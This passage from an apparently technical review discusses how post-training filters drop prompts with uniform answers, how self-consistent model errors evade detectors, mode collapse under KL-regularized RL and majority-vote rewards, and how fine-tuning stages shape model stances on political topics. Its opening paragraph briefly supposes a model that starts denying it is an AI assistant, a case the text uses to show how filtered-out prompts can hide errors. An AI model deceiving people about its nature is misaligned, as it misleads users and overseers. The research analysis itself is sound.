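The effect of dropping a prompt depends on whether it can return. *DAPO* samples prompts afresh during training, so if a model starts to make occasional mistakes on a problem it had mastered, the group contains both right and wrong answers and training can correct the mistakes. A filter that runs once, before training, removes the prompt permanently. If the model later began to deny that it is an AI assistant, the prompt that would have exposed this would no longer be in the data.

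## How often are uniform answers wrong, and how can those errors be found?

Dropping prompts with uniform answers does more harm when more of those answers are wrong, and that share varies with the questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, nearly half of GPT-4.1's most consistent answers were wrong. Such errors are hard to find because the usual warning sign, disagreement between samples, is missing.

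### Errors that persist in larger models

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these mistakes self-consistent errors. To identify them, they took a model's answer to each question at temperature zero and had Llama 3.1 70B compare it with the reference answer. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, according to the test that Kuhn and colleagues use for semantic entropy, and inconsistent otherwise.

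They counted both kinds of error on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, for five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes. The totals don't show whether models of different sizes make these errors on the same questions. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's self-consistent errors but repeat one wrong answer on questions where the smaller model's answers varied.

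The low temperature makes the answers more uniform than they would be at 1.0. Halving the temperature squares each token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model answers the Fleming question with a single token, and at a temperature of 1.0 it gives "Fleming" a probability of 90% and "le Carré" 10%. At 0.5, the probability of "Fleming" rises to 98.8%, and the chance that 15 samples all name Fleming rises from 21% to 83%. Many of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as self-consistent might therefore not have qualified at 1.0.

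Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 doesn't guarantee variety, however. *CogGym* (2026), which compares people and models on tests of cognition, reports that GPT-5.2's repeated answers at that temperature showed 72% of the variability found among people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus.

### Hard questions

When questions are difficult, a very large share of consistent answers can be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed results from 53 participants in a graduate computer science course, who sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1.0. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option multiple-choice science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of the results. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those, so 37% of all results were consistent but wrong (0.77 × 0.48). For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the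 figure was about 22%. The larger model was more consistent, but its majority answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%).

An 80% threshold is much looser than the definition in *Too Consistent to Detect*. A model that gives a wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one otherwise will produce at least one right answer in 83% of groups of eight samples, so a pass-rate filter would usually keep that prompt. But in several of Ding's cases, every participant who ran the question got the same wrong option in all 50 samples.

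Some of this agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions and checked whether each model still chose the same content. GPT-4.1 did so on only 56% and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. An open question, such as who wrote a novel, has no option positions to agree on, so the 48% may overstate how often a model holds a firm false belief. Ding also notes that a minority of the questions seem ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer.

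GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and was not trained to reason at length before answering, as many newer models are. Reasoning makes errors rarer but more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same parameters. The study took eight answers per problem and measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If five of eight wrong answers give one number and three give another, that probability is

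(5 × 4 + 3 × 2) / (8 × 7) = 0.46

This measure rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on 500 problems from MATH and from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond. Because reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes had produced at least two errors. The measure still rose in all nine comparisons with enough such problems. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average.

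### What current benchmarks measure

Two benchmarks of the latest models measure related quantities. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer consistently correctly across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

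A family counts as failed whether the model is wrong once or every time, so the remaining 14.2% is not a rate of uniform error. The same five models scored 100% on a more lenient measure that allows several attempts, which suggests that many of their failures were occasional errors that repeated sampling would expose. The prompts are also harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries.

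The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model that names a different novelist each time can have the same guessing rate as one that always names Fleming, but the rate helps set an upper limit on uniform errors. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the other 42%. It therefore gave a wrong answer to about 5% of all questions, and its uniform errors on that test can hardly be more common than that.

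### Why the usual detectors fail

Error detectors give each answer a score for how likely it is to be wrong. Tan and colleagues compared several by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

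| Detector | Evidence it uses | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings across ten samples | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Self-assessment | Probability of "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is right | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | The model's internal activations | 0.92 | 0.79 |
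| Cross-model probe | Internal activations of two models | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy does slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent errors, which supports Farquhar and colleagues' warning. It rates a correct answer that varies even a little as more likely to be wrong than an error that never varies. The declines in the other detectors are more informative, because the definition of a self-consistent error doesn't involve token probabilities or activations.

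Althoubi found that a higher token probability for the final answer was associated with correct answers when Qwen3-8B wasn't reasoning, but with wrong answers when it was. A developer who tuned a detector in one mode would need to test it again before using it in the other.

A probe is a small neural network that predicts from a model's activations whether the model's answer is right. It learns from answers already marked right or wrong. The probe's AUROC of 0.79 shows that the activations contain some information about an error even when the answers never vary. When Tan and colleagues trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on SciQ, its AUROC fell to 0.73, so some of what it learned was specific to its training data.

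### Checking with a different model

Comparing a model's answers with those of a second model may expose errors that the first makes consistently. Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Llama didn't necessarily answer the rest correctly, since it may have given a different wrong answer, or several different answers, to some of them. But in most cases, the two models' answers would have differed enough to show that something was wrong.

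Tan and colleagues used this observation to build the cross-model probe. They give a second model the question together with the first model's answer, and train another small network on the second model's activations. The final score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

λ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen by testing different values on separate data. The second model only has to read the answer, which takes much less compute than sampling many answers from it.

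For errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the first model's probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a second model gave these results:

| Second model | Best λ | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | 0.879 |

With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best λ was 1, so the activations of the model that wrote the answer added nothing. Much of the improvement probably comes from using a larger model that knows more facts. A developer training one of the strongest models available has no such model to use, so the smaller gains from the 3-billion-parameter models may be a better guide.

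Other evidence also suggests that models predict their own weaknesses poorly. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), models that process images predicted which of two kinds of question would be harder for them. They were right for 52% of pairs, which is about chance. The other models' average results identified the harder kind in 94% of pairs.

Different models share some errors, and on hard questions the overlap can be large. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on GPQA Diamond. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times out of 14, or 71%, compared with the 38% expected by chance. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong, they did so 6 times out of 12, which could be a coincidence.

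These percentages are much higher than 9.6% partly because they count only questions that both models got wrong. A four-option question also has only three wrong answers, while a trivia question can have any number. Still, it would be risky to assume that two models agree only when they are right. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, reports that eight models all failed 461 of its 2,876 questions in each of three runs, so a developer comparing any two of them on those questions would have had no right answer from either.

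False alarms are another limitation. A detector with an AUROC near 0.87 might catch 80% of errors and wrongly flag 20% of right answers. Of the 300 dropped prompts in the earlier example, 240 had uniformly right answers and 60 had uniformly wrong ones, so this detector would flag 48 errors and 48 right answers. That shortlist would be useful to a human reviewer but too unreliable for automatic correction.

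### An audit of dropped prompts

A developer could use these findings to estimate how many errors a pipeline leaves uncorrected. The audit outlined here is a proposal, but researchers have tested parts of it in other settings.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Record the reason for each removal | Proposal |
| Keep the prompt, the answers and their scores | Proposal |
| Compare the answers with a different model's | Tested on trivia and science questions, but not on dropped prompts |
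| Check a random sample by hand | Established statistical method, not tested for this purpose |
| Report the error rate by topic | Done in benchmarks, proposed for dropped prompts |

A useful record would include the filter, the policy version, the number of samples and the temperature. It would also include separate counts of all-right and all-wrong groups wherever a reference answer exists. If the text of the answers is stored, reviewers can check later whether the answers agreed in meaning or only received the same score.

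For the comparison, the developer would sample several answers from a model of a different family and sort the dropped prompts by whether the two models agree. The hand check has to cover both groups. Suppose a pipeline drops 10,000 prompts and the second model disagrees on 1,000 of them. Reviewers check 200 from each group, finding 80 errors where the models disagree and 4 where they agree. Scaling each result up to its group gives

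0.40 × 1,000 + 0.02 × 9,000 = 580 errors

or 5.8% of the dropped prompts. Simply dividing the 84 errors by the 400 checked prompts would give 21%, because the sample contains far too many disagreements. In this example the second model would miss 180 of the 580 errors, almost a third. That number is also uncertain. Four errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 5%, so the second model could be missing anywhere from about 90 to 450.

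Reviewers can be wrong too, as can the reference answers they rely on. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. People may also struggle with the same questions as models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that people got 78.8% of a set of reasoning problems right overall, but only 48.7% of those that at least three quarters of the models had failed. Reviewers should therefore know the subject and look up the answer, even when a reference answer exists.

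Checking for contradictions can reveal some errors without a reference answer. A model that attributes *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold* to Ian Fleming may also list it among John le Carré's novels, so at least one answer is wrong. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on the order of dates, the positions of places and family relationships, and found contradictions in all of them. A model that passes such a test may still be wrong. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes.

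Reporting error rates by topic matters because an average can hide a high rate in one topic. In *HumanSightBench*, all eight models failed 16% of the questions overall, but 61.8% of those that involved counting. Reporting by topic also requires a larger sample. If reviewers check 300 prompts, 30 from each of ten topics, and find no errors in one topic, the true error rate for that topic could still be as high as 10%.

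Questions about values may have no error rate to report. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that people gave the same answer to reworded versions of such questions about 85% of the time. One model did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight always did. An audit could instead list the stance the model takes on each topic, so the developer can check whether it was intended.

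## Does post-training make answers more uniform?

Post-training usually makes a model's answers more uniform, though the size of the effect researchers find depends on the training method, the task and the measure. As answers become more uniform, the filters remove more prompts in the next round, so an audit of dropped prompts can soon go out of date. The newly removed prompts may include some to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

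### How narrowing and filtering feed each other

The loop runs as follows:

1. Developers sample several answers to each prompt and drop the prompts whose answers agree.
2. They train the model on the rest, which makes the favored answers more likely.
3. Answers to the trained prompts become more uniform. Answers to other prompts may too, since the model uses the same parameters for all of them.
4. In the next round, the filters also drop the prompts that have become uniform, whether the answers are right or wrong.
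5. Later training no longer corrects the wrong ones directly, so they change only as a side effect of training on something else.

A filter can also slow the narrowing. Once a prompt is gone, training no longer pushes its answers closer together, except indirectly.

Narrowing is desirable when only mistakes disappear. A model that goes from naming Canberra in 70% of its answers to naming it every time has learned the capital of Australia, and dropping the prompt then loses little. In mode collapse, acceptable alternatives disappear, as when a model asked for a joke about coffee tells the same one every time. For factual questions, narrowing is harmful when the model settles on an error, as when a model that used to name John le Carré occasionally now always names Ian Fleming. A filter that measures only agreement among answers will drop the prompt in all three cases.

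### What the KL penalty allows

Much reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. If R(y) is the reward for answer y, π₀ the reference model and β the strength of the penalty, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence. To find the best policy, define a distribution that weights each reference probability by its reward:

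π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π from π*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π* itself. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z and leaves the odds between them:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × e^((R(A) − R(B))/β)

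The table applies this to a reference model that answers "John le Carré" 1% of the time and "Ian Fleming" 99%:

| Reward lead of the right answer | β | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the right answer at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.1 | about 22,000 | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | about 10^43 | almost 100% |

With a reliable answer key, the optimum almost completely corrects the error. But the formula describes the result of perfect optimization, and a policy that hardly ever produces the right answer approaches that result very slowly. If a filter drops the prompt, the reward for that prompt has no influence.

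*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio to explain why acceptable alternatives disappear. When β is small, even a slight difference in rewards moves nearly all the probability to the answer with the highest reward. When rewards are equal, the trained model keeps the reference model's odds, so a good answer that was 15 times rarer than another stays 15 times rarer, even if β is lowered.

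*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the penalty in the same formula prevents the policy from collapsing completely, because every answer that the reference model can give keeps a nonzero probability. But an answer with a probability of 1 in 10^43 will almost certainly never turn up in a sample.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several β values and random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favored.

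That is more collapse than the formula predicts, since equal rewards should have left the odds between 1 and 2 unchanged. The path that training takes may explain the difference. In the simple softmax model, expected-reward training raises an answer's logit at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose the policy writes 1 in 60% of samples, writes 2 in 20%, and gets the format wrong in the rest. If correctly formatted answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.8, so the logit for 1 rises at a rate of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and the logit for 2 at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The odds shift toward the more common answer although both earn the same reward, and a weak KL penalty reverses this shift slowly.

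*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that maximizing average reward pushes a model toward a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, which removes the advantage of answers that are already common. GX-Chen and colleagues instead increase the rewards of good but rare answers by just enough to cancel the higher odds that the reference model gives common ones. In many runs, their model then gave 1 and 2 about equally often. Their method can only make an answer more likely if it appears among the samples and already earns a high reward.

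Others blame the loss of diversity on the kind of KL divergence used as a penalty. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) and *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attribute it to the usual choice, the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own answers and so lets the policy neglect some good ones. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from models too simple to match their target. They argue that a language model is flexible enough to match its target, so diversity depends more on the target itself, which is determined by the rewards, the reference model and β.

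### A slight preference for familiar text

Even with a perfectly trained reward model, the judgments behind it can narrow the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They use the base model's probability as a stand-in for familiarity and write the reward as

R(y) = true quality + α ln π₀(y)

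where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × e^(true quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Equally good answers have the same second factor, so only the power affects their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the distribution as a lower temperature would.

A very small bias is enough. Suppose α is 0.1 and one joke is twice as probable as another that is just as funny. The first joke's score is higher by 0.1 × ln 2 = 0.07, so a judge would pick it 51.7% of the time. With β = 0.1, γ is 2, and the odds between the jokes go from 2 to 1 to 4 to 1. The next table continues the example over several rounds, assuming that each round reaches the optimum, that it takes the previous round's model as its reference, and that the judges' tastes stay the same:

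| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Chance that eight samples are all the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| After one round | 78% | 20% | 2% | 14% |
| After two rounds | 89% | 11% | 0.4% | 38% |
| After three rounds | 94% | 6% | 0.1% | 61% |

A filter that requires at least two different jokes would almost always keep this prompt at the start but usually drop it after three rounds, even though no joke was ever better than another.

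The same arithmetic applies to facts when the judges don't know the answer. If a model wrongly names Fleming 80% of the time and names le Carré the other 20%, and both seem equally good to the judges, a γ of 2 raises Fleming's share to 94%. The bias makes the error more frequent only because it was already the more common answer.

To look for the bias in real data, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of answers in which both answers had the same correctness rating. The answer that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. Increasing the difference in probability from one standard deviation below average to one above raised an answer's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage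 points.

These estimates use the average log-probability per token, so they don't translate directly into γ. But by the odds formula, an average that is 0.1 higher would add 0.057 to an answer's score and, with β = 0.1, multiply its odds by about 1.8. Some of the apparent bias may be justified, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clearer text may also be more probable.

### How much answers narrow

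The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work first posted in 2023 by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues as early evidence that training on a narrow set of preferred answers makes a model's output less varied in meaning.

Zhang and colleagues tracked the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 through its training stages. They converted its answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how much the embeddings differed. The base model scored 22.5% on a scale where 100% is the most diverse. The score fell during SFT and again during DPO, to 5.3%. But when the researchers asked the DPO model for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, the score rose to about 15%. Much of the variety therefore remained in the model, although ordinary sampling no longer showed it.

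Finished models also repeat themselves, but the extent is disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 real requests with no single right answer and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where unrelated text scores 0.1 to 0.2.

Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will usually be more similar than unrelated text. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that even when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. The same-request pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues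 also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier, so alternatives were possible but uncommon. Neither result shows how much of the repetition comes from post-training, since that requires comparing a model with its earlier versions.

Narrowing is easiest to see when answers should vary. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a prompt called for choosing among options with equal probability, models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. For some prompts, the top option's logit was more than 14 above the next option's, which means odds of over a million to one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would halve that gap, but the odds would still be about 1,100 to one.

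The best-known contrary finding comes from *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post from the AI company Conjecture. It compares the entropy of the next token in three OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 era: a base model, one fine-tuned on highly rated samples, and one trained with RLHF. The models were tested on a handful of prompts, mostly requests for a random whole number up to 100. The base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. Others had seen the fine-tuned model collapse onto the number 97, but the RLHF model did not do this.

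This is good evidence that RLHF doesn't always make the next token more predictable, but it is little help in judging whether whole answers become more alike. One commenter pointed out that a model can have many choices of wording at every step and still end every story with a wedding party. The post's author agreed that the effect is hard to measure and later added a note citing OpenAI's GPT-4 report as an example of RLHF lowering entropy.

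SFT also doesn't have to reduce diversity the way it did in Tülu 3. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start out more varied than the target data and others less varied, and that SFT can bring both closer to it. The variety of the examples therefore matters as much as the choice of method.

### Higher accuracy, fewer solvable problems

In mathematics and programming, researchers measure narrowing with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models trained with RLVR with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better when k was large. The base models could already produce the reasoning found in the trained models' answers.

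A hypothetical pair of problems shows how one score can rise while the other falls:

| | Success on problem A | Success on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 100% | 0.1% | 50% | 61% |

The narrowing is healthy on problem A, but on problem B the model has narrowed onto wrong answers. A filter based on eight samples would drop B 85% of the time before training and 99% of the time afterwards. RLVR never rewards a wrong answer to B, so a decline in accuracy like this must come from training on other problems or from chance.

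Later work has found the same pattern. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that RLVR often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k. *SAGE* (2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that RLVR mostly sharpens ways of reasoning the model already has. It adds that weakening the KL penalty can restore some variety, but often makes training unstable or leads the model to exploit flaws in the reward. The main reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues that curriculum training can take a model beyond what its base model could do. This fits Prakash and Buvanesh's graph-search experiment, in which easier versions of a task made the original solvable. The limit found in 2025 may therefore come from the usual choice of training problems, not from reinforcement learning in general.

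### When the majority answer becomes the reward

RLVR needs an answer key. Without one, developers can use label-free training, in which the model answers a question many times and the most common answer counts as correct. The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). It rewards agreement, so it narrows answers by design, and it rewards a wrong consensus as much as a right one.

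Training on majority answers can still work when many of those answers are wrong. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and eight samples give 15, 15, 15, 9, 20, 7, 30 and 12. The majority answer is 15, so the three samples that say 15 wrongly get a reward and the 12 wrongly gets none. The other four are wrong and get no reward, so half the rewards are accurate even though the majority answer is wrong. As training makes 15 more common, fewer rewards are accurate. Once all eight samples say 15, every reward is wrong. The rewards are also all equal, so GRPO stops reinforcing the error but can no longer correct it.

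Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with TTRL on problems from MATH and checked the rewards against the correct answers. Reward accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80% as the answers became less diverse, while majority-label accuracy stayed at around 70%. Dropping questions with a weak majority didn't raise reward accuracy, because the errors that mattered most were on questions with a strong majority.

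Their own method, CoVerRL, has the model check its reasoning as well as produce it. For each question, the model gives 32 answers, and the most common becomes the provisional label. The model then acts as a verifier and examines up to eight of the solutions that reached that answer. If it accepts more than half of them, the question stays in training. These questions also train the verifier, using solutions that reached the majority answer as correct examples and a solution with the least common answer as an incorrect one. The model also practices revising solutions that the verifier rejects.

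With CoVerRL, the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88%, and reward accuracy stayed above 90%. Across three small models, average accuracy was 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points higher than with TTRL on the first attempt, and 4.7 to 5.9 points higher after a chance to revise.

For the Qwen3 model, the verifier caught about 22% of wrong answers early in training and nearly 50% later, while rejecting about 5% of right ones. When it catches a wrong consensus, the method leaves the question out of that update, which stops training from reinforcing the error but doesn't supply a right answer. When all 32 answers to a question agree, there is no minority answer to use as the incorrect example, so the verifier learns least from the most uniform errors.

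*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) instead excludes the final answer's tokens from the update, so that training can change only the reasoning that leads to it. The paper proves that this prevents collapse onto a single answer if forcing agreement would require changing a sizable part of the reasoning. This condition seems less likely to hold for a question like the one about Fleming, which takes little or no reasoning to answer.

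### Evidence for the whole loop

None of these studies follows the whole loop over successive rounds, in which answers narrow, prompts with uniform answers are filtered out, and errors on those prompts persist. They do provide evidence for individual steps. *DAPO* reports a growing share of prompts that the model always solves, the Tülu 3 measurements show diversity falling from one stage to the next, and the pass@k results show models losing the ability to solve some problems. Pan and colleagues come closest to following the whole loop, since they tracked diversity and reward accuracy during training. But their TTRL runs did not filter out prompts with uniform answers, and they report overall shares rather than what happened to individual errors.

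A direct test would train two copies of a model for several rounds, one with the filter and one without. After each round, researchers would sample the same prompts many times and count the wrong answers that had become uniform and the prompts that the filter had dropped because of them. At the end, they would count the errors that remained. If the same errors remained in both copies, the narrowing would have caused them, and removing the filter would not help.

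## Do values set by supervised fine-tuning survive preference training?

Researchers have tracked values across training stages more closely than factual errors. In the most detailed study, SFT set the models' stances on political and moral topics, and preference training on popular datasets changed them less than SFT had. But when the paired answers took opposite stances, preference training could overturn the stances SFT had set.

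### How SFT sets a stance

Bhatia and colleagues started from four pretrained models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. During training, they repeatedly tested each model on 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions come from PRISM, a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries.

GPT-4o gives each answer a probability of support, neutrality and opposition. These are averaged for each topic, so the topic's three scores add up to 1. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

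Different SFT datasets produced different values. SFT on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral score on immigration by 0.38, and the score neared its peak in the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by an older OpenAI model, raised the neutral score by only 0.01 but the support score by 0.15. These changes reflect the datasets' examples related to the test questions, of which 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

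The people who built these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration. Even the neutrality was partly accidental. When Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals or near-refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Both count as neutral, but a developer who wanted an even-handed account of the immigration debate would be happy only with the balanced discussions.

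### Smaller shifts from ordinary preference data

The researchers then trained these models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and simple preference optimization (SimPO), a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and aims for a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

They describe the resulting changes as minimal, which is generous. The table gives the change in the neutral score after training on UltraFeedback:

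| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

All nine changes were away from neutrality. The largest change in any score was a rise of 0.27 in support for action on climate change under SimPO. Most of the changes were well below the 0.38 that SFT had added to the neutral score on immigration, so SFT seems to have had more influence, but preference training also changed values.

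Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller changes to a low value gap, meaning that the chosen and rejected answers express much the same values. They measure the gap as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities. If one answer is 80% likely to count as supportive and 20% neutral, and the other 70% and 30%, the distance is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. For a clearly supportive answer and a clearly opposed one, it is about 1.41. In both datasets, most pairs had a very small gap. The answers differed more in length, tone or style than in stance.

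### Pairs that take opposite stances

To test whether the data or the algorithms were responsible, the researchers built a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two answers to each, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. They trained one set of models with the supportive answers marked as chosen and another with the labels reversed.

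The table shows how much the score for the chosen stance changed in the smaller Llama model, which had already had SFT on WildChat:

| Topic and chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty, support | 0.00 | +0.30 | −0.01 |
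| Death penalty, oppose | +0.14 | +0.81 | −0.01 |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values from SFT, while DPO amplifies stances the model already holds and only partly shifts it toward others. On immigration, for example, when opposition was the chosen stance, most of its gain came from neutral answers, and the support score fell by only 0.06.

The shift was larger on abortion, where DPO lowered the neutral score by as much as 0.86, so it must have started at 0.86 or higher. A model that was almost always neutral on abortion came to support or oppose it, depending only on the labels. This is strong evidence that preference training can overturn a firm disposition if the preference pairs contain a clear alternative.

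PPO had almost no effect on the same model. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty and report larger changes when they weakened it. Another likely reason is that DPO trained on the supplied answers, whereas PPO trained on the model's own, which probably rarely took the chosen stance. The reward model was also trained only on supportive and opposing answers, so it had to extrapolate to neutral ones. But the experiment doesn't isolate either reason, and the learning rate for DPO was 20 times higher than for PPO or SimPO, which may explain part of DPO's advantage.

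PPO changed stances far more in models that had trained on Alpaca. When the chosen responses opposed progressive economic and social policies, PPO raised the models' opposition by 0.54 and DPO raised it by 0.31. On climate change, the figures were 0.42 and 0.11. The published results for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models are identical to two decimal places on every topic, probably because of a copying error, so it is unclear which model these numbers describe. Either way, they contradict a general rule that PPO preserves values and DPO changes them.

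### What β does in DPO

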